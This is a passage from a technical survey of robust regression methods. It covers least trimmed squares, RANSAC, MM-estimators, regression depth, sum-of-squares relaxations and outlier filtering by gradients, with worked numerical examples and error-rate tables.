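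TORRENT starts from a least-squares fit and repeatedly refits to the h points with the smallest residuals. On the six-point leverage example, (1, 1) to (5, 5) and (100, 0), with h = 5, it dropped (5, 5), kept the bad point (100, 0) and stayed at a slope of 0.003. The squared residuals of the five points it kept sum to 29.9.

Suppose the algorithm starts from the single point (3, 3) instead. The line through it and the origin has slope 1, which gives the bad point a residual of −100, so the step drops that point. The slope stays at 1, and the trimmed sum of squares is zero. Any of the five good points leads to this answer, and only (100, 0) leads back to a slope of 0.003. The algorithm keeps the result with the smallest trimmed sum of squares, so it does not need to identify the clean starts.

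A small random subset may contain none of the bad points, which a least-squares start always includes. Trimming methods can also get stuck in local minima when only the responses are corrupt. In *A Novel Framework for Improving the Breakdown Point of Robust Regression Algorithms*, Fan, Ng and Hu (2023) add a penalty for moving far from the previous estimate. The penalty lets the algorithm tolerate a larger share of bad responses but does not protect against bad covariates.

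### The number of random starts

If a share ε of the data is bad, the chance that p randomly drawn points are all good is about (1 − ε)^p. To have a 99% chance of at least one clean start, one needs

N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^p)

starts.

| ε | p = 5 | p = 20 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 36 | 170,000 |
| 25% | 17 | 1,450 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 40% | 57 | 126,000 | 7 × 10²² |

With five coefficients, the search is quick even at 40% contamination. With 100 coefficients, a computer that tries a million starts per second needs about 166 days at 25% contamination and about two billion years at 40%.

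RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published in 1981 for image analysis, depends on the same calculation. It repeatedly draws a minimal subset, fits the model to it, counts how many of the remaining points lie within a fixed tolerance of the fit, and keeps the fit with the highest count. The user has to supply the tolerance, but the good points need not be a majority as long as the bad points do not fit a model of their own. Many problems in computer vision have few unknowns. For example, fitting a plane in a three-dimensional scan takes three points, so about 70 draws suffice even if 60% of the points are bad. With 100 coefficients, RANSAC is infeasible, as is any other method that relies on drawing a clean subset.

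A start with no outliers can still be a poor one. If the p points lie close together, small errors in their responses turn into large errors in the coefficients. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2016) account for this in *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator*. They prove that 4(2n/h)^p ln(1/δ) random starts suffice, with probability 1 − δ, for a fit whose root-mean-square residual on the h points it fits best is within a constant factor of the optimum. The factor depends on how evenly the good covariates are spread. For p = 5, h = 0.75n and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2,500 starts instead of 17. It is pessimistic because the proof leaves out the improvement from concentration steps, but some data sets are that difficult. Bernholt (2006), in *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute*, constructed one on which the LTS routine in R finds a correct answer with probability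 below 0.0001.

### S- and MM-estimators

High breakdown also reduces statistical efficiency. The error of LMS shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. The error of LTS shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), but Rousseeuw's formula for its variance gives an efficiency of only 7% on normal data when h is about n/2, and 28% when h = 0.75n. One remedy is to delete as outliers all points whose residuals from the robust fit exceed three or four times a robust scale estimate, then run least squares on the rest.

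S-estimators, which Rousseeuw and Víctor Yohai developed in 1984, replace the median with a smoother measure of spread. For each candidate b, the scale s(b) is the number s that solves

(1/n) Σ ρ(rᵢ(b)/s) = 1/2,

and the estimate is the b with the smallest s(b). The loss ρ rises from 0 to a maximum of 1 and stays there. A common choice is the loss belonging to Tukey's biweight, with its cut-off c at 1.547. A bad point can contribute no more than 1 to the sum, so fewer than half of the points cannot push the average to 1/2 on their own, and the breakdown point is again close to 50%. The efficiency is 29%, much better than that of LTS but still low.

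In 1987 Yohai found a way to combine this protection with high efficiency, the MM-estimator:

1. Compute an S-estimate.
2. Compute the scale s of its residuals and hold it fixed from then on.
3. Starting from the S-estimate, lower Σρ₁(rᵢ/s) by iterative reweighting, where ρ₁ is the same loss with the wider cut-off of 4.685.

The result has an efficiency of 95% and keeps the breakdown point of the first step. At the S-estimate the average of ρ is 1/2, and ρ₁ is never larger than ρ, so step 3 starts with an average loss of at most 1/2 and can only reduce it. A fit very far from the truth would have enormous residuals at nearly all the good points. Each of these points would have a loss of 1, and as they make up more than half of the data, the average would exceed 1/2, so step 3 cannot end at such a fit.

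The extra efficiency comes from giving weight to more points. A point three standard deviations from the fit has a weight of 0.35 in step 3 and no weight in the S-estimate, so bad points at moderate distances can bias the final answer. The third step also saves no computing time, because the S-estimate still requires a search over random subsets. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* points out that this search becomes infeasible when p is large.

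### Regression depth and the optimal error

A breakdown point of 50% guarantees only that the error is finite, and the error can still be large. Suppose there is one standard normal covariate, normal noise with standard deviation σ, and unlimited data, of which a fraction ε = 10% are bad points placed far out on a line whose slope is wrong by B. The bad points have zero residuals from that line, so the LMS strip around it needs to cover only 44% of the good points to contain half of the data, compared with 56% for the strip around the true line. The good points are more spread out around the wrong line, by a factor of √(1 + B²/σ²), but its strip is still narrower than the true line's as long as B is below 0.83σ.

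The table gives this worst-case bias for LMS, for LTS with h = n/2, and for a third estimator, the deepest fit.

| ε | LMS | LTS | Deepest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22σ | 0.26σ | 0.016σ |
| 10% | 0.83σ | 1.0σ | 0.18σ |
| 25% | 2.0σ | 2.8σ | 0.58σ |
| 40% | 6.5σ | 13σ | 1.7σ |

For small ε, the bias of LMS and LTS grows like √ε, while that of the deepest fit grows like ε.

The deepest fit maximises regression depth, a measure that Rousseeuw and Mia Hubert introduced in 1999. The depth of a candidate b is

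D(b) = min over u of the share of points with (uᵀxᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢᵀb) ≥ 0,

where u runs over all directions in the space of covariates. If b is correct, positive and negative residuals are equally common on either side of any dividing plane, and the depth is about one half. If b is wrong, there is a direction in which the residuals mostly have the opposite sign from uᵀx, and the depth is lower. Only the signs matter, so a leverage point counts as one vote, like any other point. With a single covariate, the deepest slope is simply the median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ. In the six-point example five of these are 1 and the sixth is 0, so the median is 1.

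Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that maximising depth gives the best possible order of error under Huber contamination,

σ(√(p/n) + ε).

For standard normal covariates the core of the argument is short. At the true coefficients the clean data have depth 1/2, and mixing in a share ε of bad points leaves at least (1 − ε)/2. Now take a candidate that is wrong by a vector of length δ, and let u point in the direction of the error. The share of clean points that satisfy the inequality is

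1/2 − arctan(δ/σ)/π,

because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution. Bad points can add at most ε to the candidate's depth. It can therefore match the true coefficients only if arctan(δ/σ)/π is at most ε/(1 − ε), which means

δ ≤ σ tan(πε/(1 − ε)).

This bound is 0.36σ at ε = 10% for any number of covariates. It is finite only for ε below one third, so the deepest fit is less resistant to extreme contamination, but its bias is much smaller at ordinary levels. In a finite sample, the observed shares differ from the true ones by order √(p/n), uniformly over all candidates and directions, which adds the first term of the error.

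The two terms are equal when nε = √(np). With 10,000 points and five coefficients, about 220 bad points therefore add no more error than ordinary noise, up to constants. If only s of the p coefficients are nonzero, restricting the search to such candidates replaces p in the first term with s·log(ep/s). Gao also cites earlier work showing that a good error rate under Huber contamination implies a high breakdown point but not the reverse, as the first two columns of the table illustrate.

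Because the objective is a minimum over u, finding the maximiser requires checking every direction for every candidate. Known exact methods take time exponential in p.

### The cost of exact computation

Rousseeuw's guarantees hold for the exact minimiser, but not necessarily for an approximate one. Several results indicate that the exact minimiser is hard to compute.

Bernholt showed that computing LMS, LTS and several related estimators is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute them for every data set in time polynomial in both n and p. Polynomial algorithms do exist for a small, fixed p. In *On the Least Median Square Problem*, Erickson, Har-Peled and Mount (2005) compute LMS exactly in about n^p log n steps, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 1,000 points and five coefficients.

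They also argue that little improvement is possible. Their lower bound of order n^p assumes the affine degeneracy conjecture, which states that deciding whether any p + 1 of n given points in p-dimensional space lie on a common plane takes on the order of n^p steps. This problem is linked to LMS because such points fit into a strip of width zero. Many researchers believe the conjecture, but the best lower bound proved in a general model of computation is only of order n log n. Under the same assumption, even finding a strip within a constant factor of the narrowest takes on the order of n^(p−1) steps.

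Less is known about LTS. *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact algorithm that takes n² steps for a line and n^(p+1) for three or more coefficients. It also gives a lower bound of n^(p−1), again based on the conjecture, for approximating the minimum trimmed sum of squares when h is a fixed share of n below 1. If both a slightly higher sum and slightly fewer than h points are acceptable, a fit can be computed from a random sample of the data in time that grows linearly with n but exponentially with p.

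The consensus problem that RANSAC tackles is no easier. According to *Outlier-Robust Estimation*, if NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time or somewhat longer, then no algorithm that fast can identify the outliers in the worst case, even approximately.

Worst-case bounds do not rule out good performance on typical data. In *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) solve a version of LTS that adds a fixed penalty μ for each discarded point, instead of fixing h, and a small penalty on large coefficients. For given coefficients, it is best to keep a point exactly when its residual is at most √(2μ) in absolute value. Each point is therefore kept within a band of the coefficient space, and the edges of these bands divide the space into at most about n^p regions. Within a region the set of discarded points is fixed, so a single regularised least-squares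 fit finds the best coefficients.

Their program uses this structure to rule out large groups of regions at once. On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 covariates, it took one minute to find a solution and prove that it was within 1% of the optimum. No competing method did this within an hour. Earlier exact solvers based on integer programming could typically handle only about 100 points and 10 covariates.

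The lower bounds also concern a harder task than estimation: minimising a given criterion on every data set, including sets in which no point follows a linear model. An estimator only has to come close to the true coefficients when most of the data follow such a model. For normal covariates, Diakonikolas and colleagues list several polynomial-time algorithms, the earliest from 2017, that reach or nearly reach Gao's rate without computing LMS, LTS or regression depth.

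## The 2018 sum-of-squares algorithm for regression

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for regression under strong contamination, where an adversary may alter both covariates and responses. A 2017 method by Du, Balakrishnan and Singh had handled normal data under the milder Huber contamination. The 2018 algorithm allows many other distributions, which matters because few real covariates are normal, and it does not assume that a linear model is true. The goal is to find a linear function with mean squared error on clean data close to that of the best linear function, whose coefficients are written b* below.

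### The ideal problem

The starting point is a search for coefficients b and a share 1 − ε of the sample on which the squared error of b is least. This is least trimmed squares with h = (1 − ε)n. Klivans and colleagues write it as a problem about polynomials. For each observed point (xᵢ, yᵢ) there is a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 if the point is kept, and a guess (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) at what the point was before the adversary acted. The task is to minimise

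(1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − bᵀx′ᵢ)²

over b, the weights and the guesses, subject to

Σ wᵢ = (1 − ε)n,

wᵢ² = wᵢ,

wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = 0,

wᵢ(yᵢ − y′ᵢ) = 0.

The second line allows only the weights 0 and 1. The last two lines make the guess equal the observed point wherever the weight is 1. Where the weight is 0, the guess can lie on the fitted plane and add no error, so the minimum is the same as for trimming. The true clean sample is one of the permitted guesses, so the minimum is at most the error of b* on the clean sample.

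However, a small minimum does not guarantee a good fit to the clean data. Suppose a single covariate is zero at 950 of 1,000 points and ±4.47 at the other 50, so that its variance is 1, and suppose y = x without noise. Only the 50 nonzero points contain information about the slope. With ε = 5%, an adversary can replace all of them with points on the line y = −x. The slope −1 then fits all 1,000 points perfectly, but its mean squared error on the clean data is 4, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. No method can determine which slope is correct, because a true slope of −1 would have produced the same data without corruption.

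A smaller ε does not help if the nonzero values are rarer and larger. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) uses such a covariate to prove that finite variance is not enough for robust regression, even without noise. Klivans and colleagues give a similar example with responses between −1 and 1. With clean data, by contrast, if bounded responses follow a linear function exactly, the error of ordinary least squares tends to zero as the sample grows, for every distribution of the covariates.

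### Hypercontractivity

The example fails because a few points account for all of the covariate's variance. To exclude such cases, Klivans and colleagues assume that the covariates are hypercontractive, which means that for some constant C and every direction v,

E[(vᵀx)⁴] ≤ C² (E[(vᵀx)²])².

The ratio of the two moments is 3 in every direction for centred normal covariates, so C = √3. The ratio is at most 3 for independent random signs. It is 1/ε, or 20, for the covariate above, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

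By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any set A of points that makes up a share ε of the data satisfies

E[(vᵀx)² · 1_A] ≤ √ε · √E[(vᵀx)⁴] ≤ C√ε · E[(vᵀx)²],

where 1_A equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. A share ε of the points can therefore carry at most a share C√ε of the variance in any direction. For normal covariates and ε = 1%, the bound is 17%, and the most extreme 1% of the points in fact carry 8.5%.

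The condition still holds after any linear change of the covariates, such as converting square metres to square feet. The constant C therefore does not depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the covariates over all directions.

### The certification lemma

The central lemma of the 2018 paper states that if b fits the guessed sample well, it also fits the clean sample well. Let err(b) be the mean squared error of b on the clean sample and err′(b) its mean squared error on the guessed sample. The proof has three steps.

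1. *Overlap.* The adversary changed at most εn points and the weights drop another εn, so the clean and guessed samples agree on at least (1 − 2ε)n points. These points contribute at most err′(b) to err(b).
2. *Cauchy–Schwarz.* The remaining points make up a share of at most 2ε. They contribute at most √(2ε) · √E[(y − bᵀx)⁴], with the average taken over the clean sample.
3. *The moment bound.* The residual y − bᵀx is the sum of the best function's residual, y − b*ᵀx, and (b* − b)ᵀx. Hypercontractivity bounds the fourth moment of the second part by its second moment, which is small if both b and b* fit well.

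Put together, with m = √E[(y − b*ᵀx)⁴], the steps give

err(b) ≤ err′(b) + √(2ε) · (2C · err(b) + 8C · m).

The unknown err(b) appears on both sides, but if 2C√(2ε) is below 0.9, one can move it to the left and divide. The result is

err(b) ≤ (1 + cC√ε) · err′(b) + cC√ε · m

for some constant c. The inequality holds for every b and every permitted guess, whatever the adversary did. It applies in particular to the exact solution of the ideal problem, so trimming at the right level already has this guarantee.

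The constants are large. For normal covariates and normal noise with variance σ², the three steps bound the error of the exact solution by 8.6σ² at ε = 1% and by 1.4σ² at ε = 0.01%. The best possible error is σ².

### Pseudo-distributions and sum-of-squares proofs

Computing least trimmed squares exactly is NP-hard in general, so Klivans and colleagues replace it with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions.

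Searching for a probability distribution over solutions (w, b, x′, y′) with the smallest average error gives the same minimum as searching for a single solution, but writing down a distribution over many variables can take exponentially many numbers. However, the objective and constraints involve only averages of products of a few variables, such as w₁w₂. The relaxation keeps a table of these averages and drops the requirement that they come from a real distribution.

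A pseudo-distribution of degree d is such a table. It assigns a number Ẽ[m] to every product m of at most d variables, and Ẽ extends linearly to polynomials. The table must satisfy Ẽ[1] = 1 and Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2. For each constraint f = 0, it must also satisfy Ẽ[fq] = 0 whenever fq has degree at most d. Every real distribution over solutions gives a table that meets these conditions, but some tables that meet them don't come from any real distribution.

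Three variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ that can each be +1 or −1 are enough to show this. At least two of them are always equal, so s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ is either 3 or −1, and its average under a real distribution cannot be below −1. Now set Ẽ[sᵢ] = 0, Ẽ[sᵢ²] = 1 and Ẽ[sᵢsⱼ] = −1/2 for each pair. For any numbers a₀ to a₃,

Ẽ[(a₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃)²] = a₀² + ½[(a₁ − a₂)² + (a₁ − a₃)² + (a₂ − a₃)²],

which is never negative. The table is therefore a valid pseudo-distribution of degree 2, although it gives the sum an average of −1.5.

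At degree 4 this is no longer possible. Let g = 1 + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃. Since sᵢ² = 1, we have g² = 4g, and so g = (g/2)². Every degree-4 pseudo-distribution that satisfies the constraints therefore has Ẽ[g] = Ẽ[(g/2)²] ≥ 0, so the average of s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ is at least −1.

The identity g = (g/2)² is a sum-of-squares proof that g ≥ 0. In general, such a proof writes a polynomial as a sum of squares plus multiples of the equation constraints, and its degree is the highest degree of any term. If there are inequality constraints, the proof may also multiply squares by them. When the degree is at most d, applying Ẽ to both sides shows that the inequality holds for every pseudo-distribution of degree d, so it remains valid after the relaxation. True inequalities without such a low-degree proof may fail.

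Klivans and colleagues show that the certification lemma has a low-degree proof. Splitting the sample into two parts is an identity. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality follows from

(Σaᵢ²)(Σcᵢ²) − (Σaᵢcᵢ)² = Σ (aᵢcⱼ − aⱼcᵢ)²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs i < j. Square roots are not polynomials, so the proof uses a squared version of the lemma.

The moment bound needs a stronger assumption than before. The difference C²(E[(vᵀx)²])² − E[(vᵀx)⁴] must be a sum of squares as a polynomial in v. For independent signs with C² = 3, the difference equals 2Σvᵢ⁴, which is a sum of squares. Klivans and colleagues call distributions that meet this condition certifiably hypercontractive. They include normal distributions, strongly log-concave distributions (whose densities fall off at least as fast as a normal density), distributions with independent bounded components, and linear transformations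 of all these.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

With bounded fourth moments, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Among the pseudo-distributions that satisfy the constraints, find the one that minimises Ẽ of the squared objective.
2. Return Ẽ[b], which consists of the p entries for the coefficients in the table.

The first step is a semidefinite program. The condition on squares means that a matrix with entries Ẽ[m₁m₂] has no negative eigenvalues, and the set of such matrices is convex. For N variables and degree d, the running time is N raised to a multiple of d, which is polynomial in N when d is fixed.

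The guarantee follows from three facts. First, the relaxed minimum is at most the error of b* on the clean sample, because the relaxation permits a distribution concentrated on the true solution. Second, the certification lemma bounds the pseudo-average Ẽ[err(b)] in terms of this minimum. Third, the error of the averaged coefficients Ẽ[b] is at most Ẽ[err(b)], because the difference between the two is an average of nonnegative terms Ẽ[(xᵀ(b − Ẽ[b]))²]. The program may therefore mix many different good fits, and their average is still good. Only this analysis uses the clean sample, so the algorithm does not need to know which points are clean.

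If the responses are bounded and the sample is large enough, the result b̂ satisfies, with high probability,

err(b̂) ≤ (1 + cC√ε) · err(b*) + cC√ε · √E[(y − b*ᵀx)⁴] + τ,

where err now refers to the whole clean population and more data make τ as small as desired. (The theorem also clips predictions to the known range of the responses.) For noise with variance σ², the error in excess of the best possible is thus of order √ε·σ², whatever the condition number. If the clean responses follow a linear function exactly, both main terms vanish, and the algorithm recovers that function to any accuracy even though a fixed share of the points is corrupt.

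If all moments up to an even order k obey a similar bound, Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, replaces √ε with ε^(1 − 2/k). The exponent approaches 1 as k grows. When the covariates have variance 1, the error in the coefficients is the square root of the excess error, so it approaches order √ε. The bias of least trimmed squares on normal data grew at the same rate.

Klivans and colleagues extend the method to polynomial regression, which uses products of the covariates as further covariates and needs the moment bound for polynomials. They also treat regression with absolute error, which does not require hypercontractivity. Its excess error is of order √(κε) times the typical size of the responses, so it does not vanish when there is no noise. This result is consistent with the example with 950 zeros, where the wrong slope of −1 has a mean squared error of 4 but a mean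 absolute error of only 2√ε, or 0.45, which tends to zero with ε.

All these results require most of the data to be clean. When the clean share α is below one half, the algorithm in *List-decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) returns a list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list has at most a constant times 1/α entries. The algorithm also uses sums of squares, but it requires the clean covariates to be anti-concentrated, meaning that no direction v has too many points x with vᵀx close to zero.

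### A lower bound with a gap

The March 2018 version of the paper also states a matching lower bound, that with bounded fourth moments no method can make the excess error shrink faster than √ε. The proof uses a covariate that equals ±δ^(−1/4) with probability δ, where δ is of order ε, and is nearly zero otherwise. Its fourth moment is about 1, but its second moment is only about √δ. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment, C², is therefore about 1/δ. This grows without limit as ε falls, so the example lies outside the class of distributions that the lower bound is meant to cover. Bakshi and Prasad later proved rates faster than this bound would allow.

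### Faster rates

Klivans and colleagues bound the total squared error on the points where the two samples differ. Bakshi and Prasad use the fact that least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the covariates. Let b₁ and b₂ be the least-squares fits to two data sets that differ in a share ε of their points, and let Σ be the matrix E₁[xxᵀ], with E₁ the average over the first data set. Since E₁[x(y − xᵀb₁)] = 0,

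Σ(b₁ − b₂) = E₁[x(y − xᵀb₂)].

The same average over the second data set is zero as well. The points that the two data sets share therefore cancel, and only those that differ contribute. In any direction v, Hölder's inequality bounds contributions of the form (vᵀx) · residual by

ε^(3/4) · (E[(vᵀx)⁴ · residual⁴])^(1/4).

If the noise is independent of the covariates, the last average is a product of two fourth moments, both bounded by assumption. The coefficient error is then of order ε^(3/4)σ, and the excess squared error is of order ε^(3/2)σ². If the noise may depend on the covariates, separating the two factors takes another Cauchy–Schwarz step, and the excess squared error rises to order εσ².

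Bakshi and Prasad prove the faster rate under a condition weaker than full independence, which they call negatively correlated moments. For r up to k, the average of (vᵀx)^r · residual^r must be at most a constant times the product of the separate averages. Roughly, the noise may vary with the covariates but must not be much larger where the covariates are extreme.

To turn the argument into an algorithm, they add constraints to the 2018 polynomial system, which contained only the overlap constraints. The new constraints require the guessed sample to have bounded moments, b to be its least-squares fit, and the moment condition to hold. The table compares the excess squared errors for k = 4 as multiples of σ², omitting constants. It includes an algorithm that Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Jacob Steinhardt developed independently in 2020.

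| | Independent noise | Arbitrary noise | Independent noise at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | √ε | √ε | 0.1 |
| Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt | ε | ε | 0.01 |
| Bakshi and Prasad | ε^(3/2) | ε | 0.001 |

For general k, Bakshi and Prasad's exponents are 2 − 2/k and 2 − 4/k. With normal covariates, letting k grow like log(1/ε) reduces the error in the coefficients to order σε·log(1/ε), close to the optimum that Gao proved for regression depth. But the exponent of the running time then also grows with log(1/ε).

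An example adapted from the paper's shows why arbitrary noise is harder. Let x be ±3.16 at 1% of the points and uniform between −1 and 1 at the rest, so that the rare points account for 23% of the variance of x. In one population, y is x plus ordinary noise at every point. A second population is the same except at the rare points, where y is noise alone. The best slope is 1 in the first population and 0.77 in the second. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can make either population look like the other, so any estimate of the slope is off by at least 0.11 in one of them. If the share of rare points is ε and their value is ±ε^(−1/4), the excess error is of order ε, which matches the upper bound. The ratio C² stays below 11 as ε varies.

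Bakshi and Prasad also describe their rate for independent noise as optimal, but the evidence for that is weaker because the constant C in their example grows as ε falls, as it does in the 2018 lower bound. It remains open whether ε^(3/2) is the best possible rate when C is fixed.

### The size of the computation

Neither paper reports an experiment. The semidefinite program has a variable for every weight, every coefficient and every number in the guessed sample, for a total of n(p + 2) + p. With 100 points and two coefficients, that is 402 variables. A pseudo-distribution of degree 4 requires an 81,406 × 81,406 matrix, which takes up 53 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For the same problem at 25% contamination, six random starts give least trimmed squares a 99% chance of at least one clean start.

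For 1,000 points and ten coefficients, the matrix has 72 million rows and takes up about 42 petabytes. These figures are underestimates, because the squared objective has degree 8 in these variables. The analysis also needs on the order of p² points for k = 4, according to the comparison in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026).

The guarantee is also proven only for very low contamination. The sum-of-squares version of the certification lemma assumes that 100C√ε is below 0.9, which for normal covariates limits ε to about 27 points in a million. Klivans and colleagues did not try to optimise this constant, and the method may well tolerate more contamination, but this is hard to test because the algorithm cannot easily be run.

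Faster methods avoid the semidefinite program. Diakonikolas and Kane describe repeated removal of outliers as the method of choice in practice for estimating a mean. Jambulapati, Li and colleagues write in *Robust Regression Revisited* that the earlier fast algorithms for regression either remove outliers in this way or run gradient descent with robust estimates of the gradient.

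## Sever: removing outliers by their gradients

The faster methods for robust regression build on work on a simpler problem, estimating the mean of points with many coordinates. The median solves this problem in one dimension, but with many coordinates, errors too small to notice in any single coordinate can add up to a large overall error.

Suppose each point in a large sample has 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, so the true mean is zero, and an adversary moves 5% of the points to (1, 1, …, 1). A value of 1 is ordinary in any coordinate, and the bad points' length of √10,000 = 100 is ordinary too, since nearly all clean points have lengths between 97 and 103. But the sample mean moves by 0.05 in every coordinate, for a total distance of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The median of each coordinate moves by 0.066, its worst-case bias at this level of contamination, for a total distance of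 6.6. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the data, moves by 5.3. Deleting the points furthest from the sample mean removes clean points first, because the bad points are 95 away from it and the clean ones about 100.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) points out that both kinds of median can have an error of order ε√p in p dimensions. The Tukey median, which uses the same idea as regression depth, avoids the √p factor, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in p.

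The bad points are obvious if we project every point onto the direction of (1, 1, …, 1). The clean points become standard normal numbers, nearly all between −4 and 4, and the bad points all land at 100. The variance along this direction is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² ≈ 476, while clean data would have a variance of 1. We don't need to know the direction in advance, because we can compute the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the direction in which the sample varies most.

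### The filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called the filter. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction v in which they vary most, and let λ be the variance along it.
3. If λ is about as small as clean data would make it, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, give each point a score, its squared distance from the mean along v.
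5. Draw a threshold at random between zero and the largest score, remove every point whose score reaches it, and go back to step 1.

A point's chance of removal is its score divided by the largest score. In the example, the mean starts at 5 along the line, so each bad point has a score of 95² = 9,025. The clean points have an average score of 26, and hardly any exceed 90. A random threshold between 0 and 9,025 has a 99% chance of being above 90. When it is, the filter removes all the bad points and almost no clean ones. The variance then falls to 1, and the algorithm returns the mean.

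The random threshold comes from a second paper, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017). The 2016 filter finds a distance beyond which the sample has more points than a normal distribution allows, and removes everything further out. This requires knowing how the clean data's tails behave, whereas the random version needs only an upper limit on the clean data's variance.

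Step 3 is safe because bad points cannot move the mean far without also raising the variance. Suppose a share ε of the points is bad and their average lies a distance D from the clean average. They shift the overall mean by εD and add at least ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. It follows that

shift ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

For λ = 476 and ε = 5%, this gives 5.0, which matches the actual shift. If an adversary places the bad points at a distance of only 3, where they look like clean ones, they raise the variance to 1.38 and move the mean by 0.15. The filter may never find these points, but they do little harm.

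How small λ has to be depends on what we know about the clean data. If they are normal with variance 1 in every direction, the filter can stop once λ is within order ε log(1/ε) of 1. Only the excess over 1 can then come from a shift, so the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), close to the best possible. If we know only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the filter stops at λ = 9σ² and the error is of order σ√ε. No method can improve on that order under this assumption. For example, the clean data might equal 4.47 with probability 5% and zero otherwise, which gives a mean of 0.22 and a variance of 0.95. If an adversary replaces the 5% with zeros, all the data are zero and no method can recover the original mean.

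The expected number of points the filter removes from any group is proportional to the group's total score, and the average score over all points is λ. A clean point's average score is the clean variance plus the squared shift of the mean, and the squared shift is at most ελ/(1 − ε). With a clean variance of 1, ε = 5% and λ = 9, clean points therefore account for at most 16% of the total score, and so for at most 16% of the expected removals. Their share is smaller for larger λ, and in the example above it is 5%. An unlucky threshold can remove many clean points in one round, but Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 2/3 the total number removed stays of order εn. Their result requires on the order of (p/ε) log p points.

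Their first implementation did not remove any outliers in many realistic cases. In the 2017 paper they measured distances from the median instead of the mean along v, and adjusted the threshold until the filter removed between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the data. They tested this version on normally distributed data with 100 to 400 coordinates and 10% contamination. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points. The error grew with the dimension for the plain mean, the geometric median, a version of RANSAC and a simple rule for deleting distant points.

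They also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two directions of largest variance are known to reproduce a rough map of Europe. A few artificial points destroyed the map, and filtering largely restored it. Variance alone does not distinguish a small genuine group from a planted one, so the filter also removed some real people, mainly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

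### Gradients in place of points

In regression, a leverage point can have a small residual, and a clean point with unusual covariates is not an error. Neither the residuals nor the covariates alone are therefore a good basis for filtering. The filter can instead be applied to the gradients. The squared-error loss of point i is ½(xᵢᵀb − yᵢ)², and its gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to the coefficients b, is

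gᵢ = xᵢ(xᵢᵀb − yᵢ).

A point's gradient is its pull on the fit, with the sign reversed. Least squares chooses the b at which the gradients of all the points average to zero. In robust regression, the goal is to find the b at which this average is zero for the clean population. Estimating the clean average at a given b is a mean estimation problem in p dimensions.

The six-point example with the leverage point (100, 0) shows the difference. The table gives the values at the least-squares fit.

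| Point | Residual | Gradient | Score (squared gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 1.99 | −3.98 | 16 |
| (3, 3) | 2.98 | −8.95 | 80 |
| (4, 4) | 3.98 | −15.9 | 253 |
| (5, 5) | 4.97 | −24.9 | 618 |
| (100, 0) | −0.55 | 54.7 | 2,992 |

The bad point has the smallest residual and the largest gradient. The gradients sum to zero, so its gradient alone must balance the other five. The filter is certain to remove it, and has a 21% chance of removing (5, 5) as well. A fit to whichever clean points remain has a slope of exactly 1.

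The gradients depend on b, which complicates matters. With standard normal covariates and noise of variance σ², the clean gradients have a variance of up to

σ² + 2‖b − β‖²

in some direction, where β stands for the true coefficients and ‖b − β‖ for the distance between b and β. Far from the truth, the clean gradients are widely spread and bad ones can hide among them. Near the truth, only the noise remains. A method should therefore estimate the gradients again as b improves.

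### Robust gradient descent

The direct way to do this is to modify gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly moves b a short way against the average gradient. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues replace the average at every step with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. They use an estimator that Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published in 2016, at the same time as the filter. It discards gross outliers, then splits the space into two halves, one with the directions of largest variance and one with the rest. It uses the ordinary mean in the low-variance half, where that is accurate enough, and repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until only one dimension is left.

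Each estimated gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors do not build up. For standard normal covariates, the true gradient at b is b − β, so a step of size 1 using the exact gradient would land on β. With an estimated gradient, the new distance from β equals the error of the estimate. That error is at most a‖b − β‖ + c, where a and c are of order √(ε log p) and σ√(ε log p) in large samples. If a is one half, each new distance is at most half the previous one plus c, so a starting distance of 10 falls to at most about 0.01 + 2c after ten steps.

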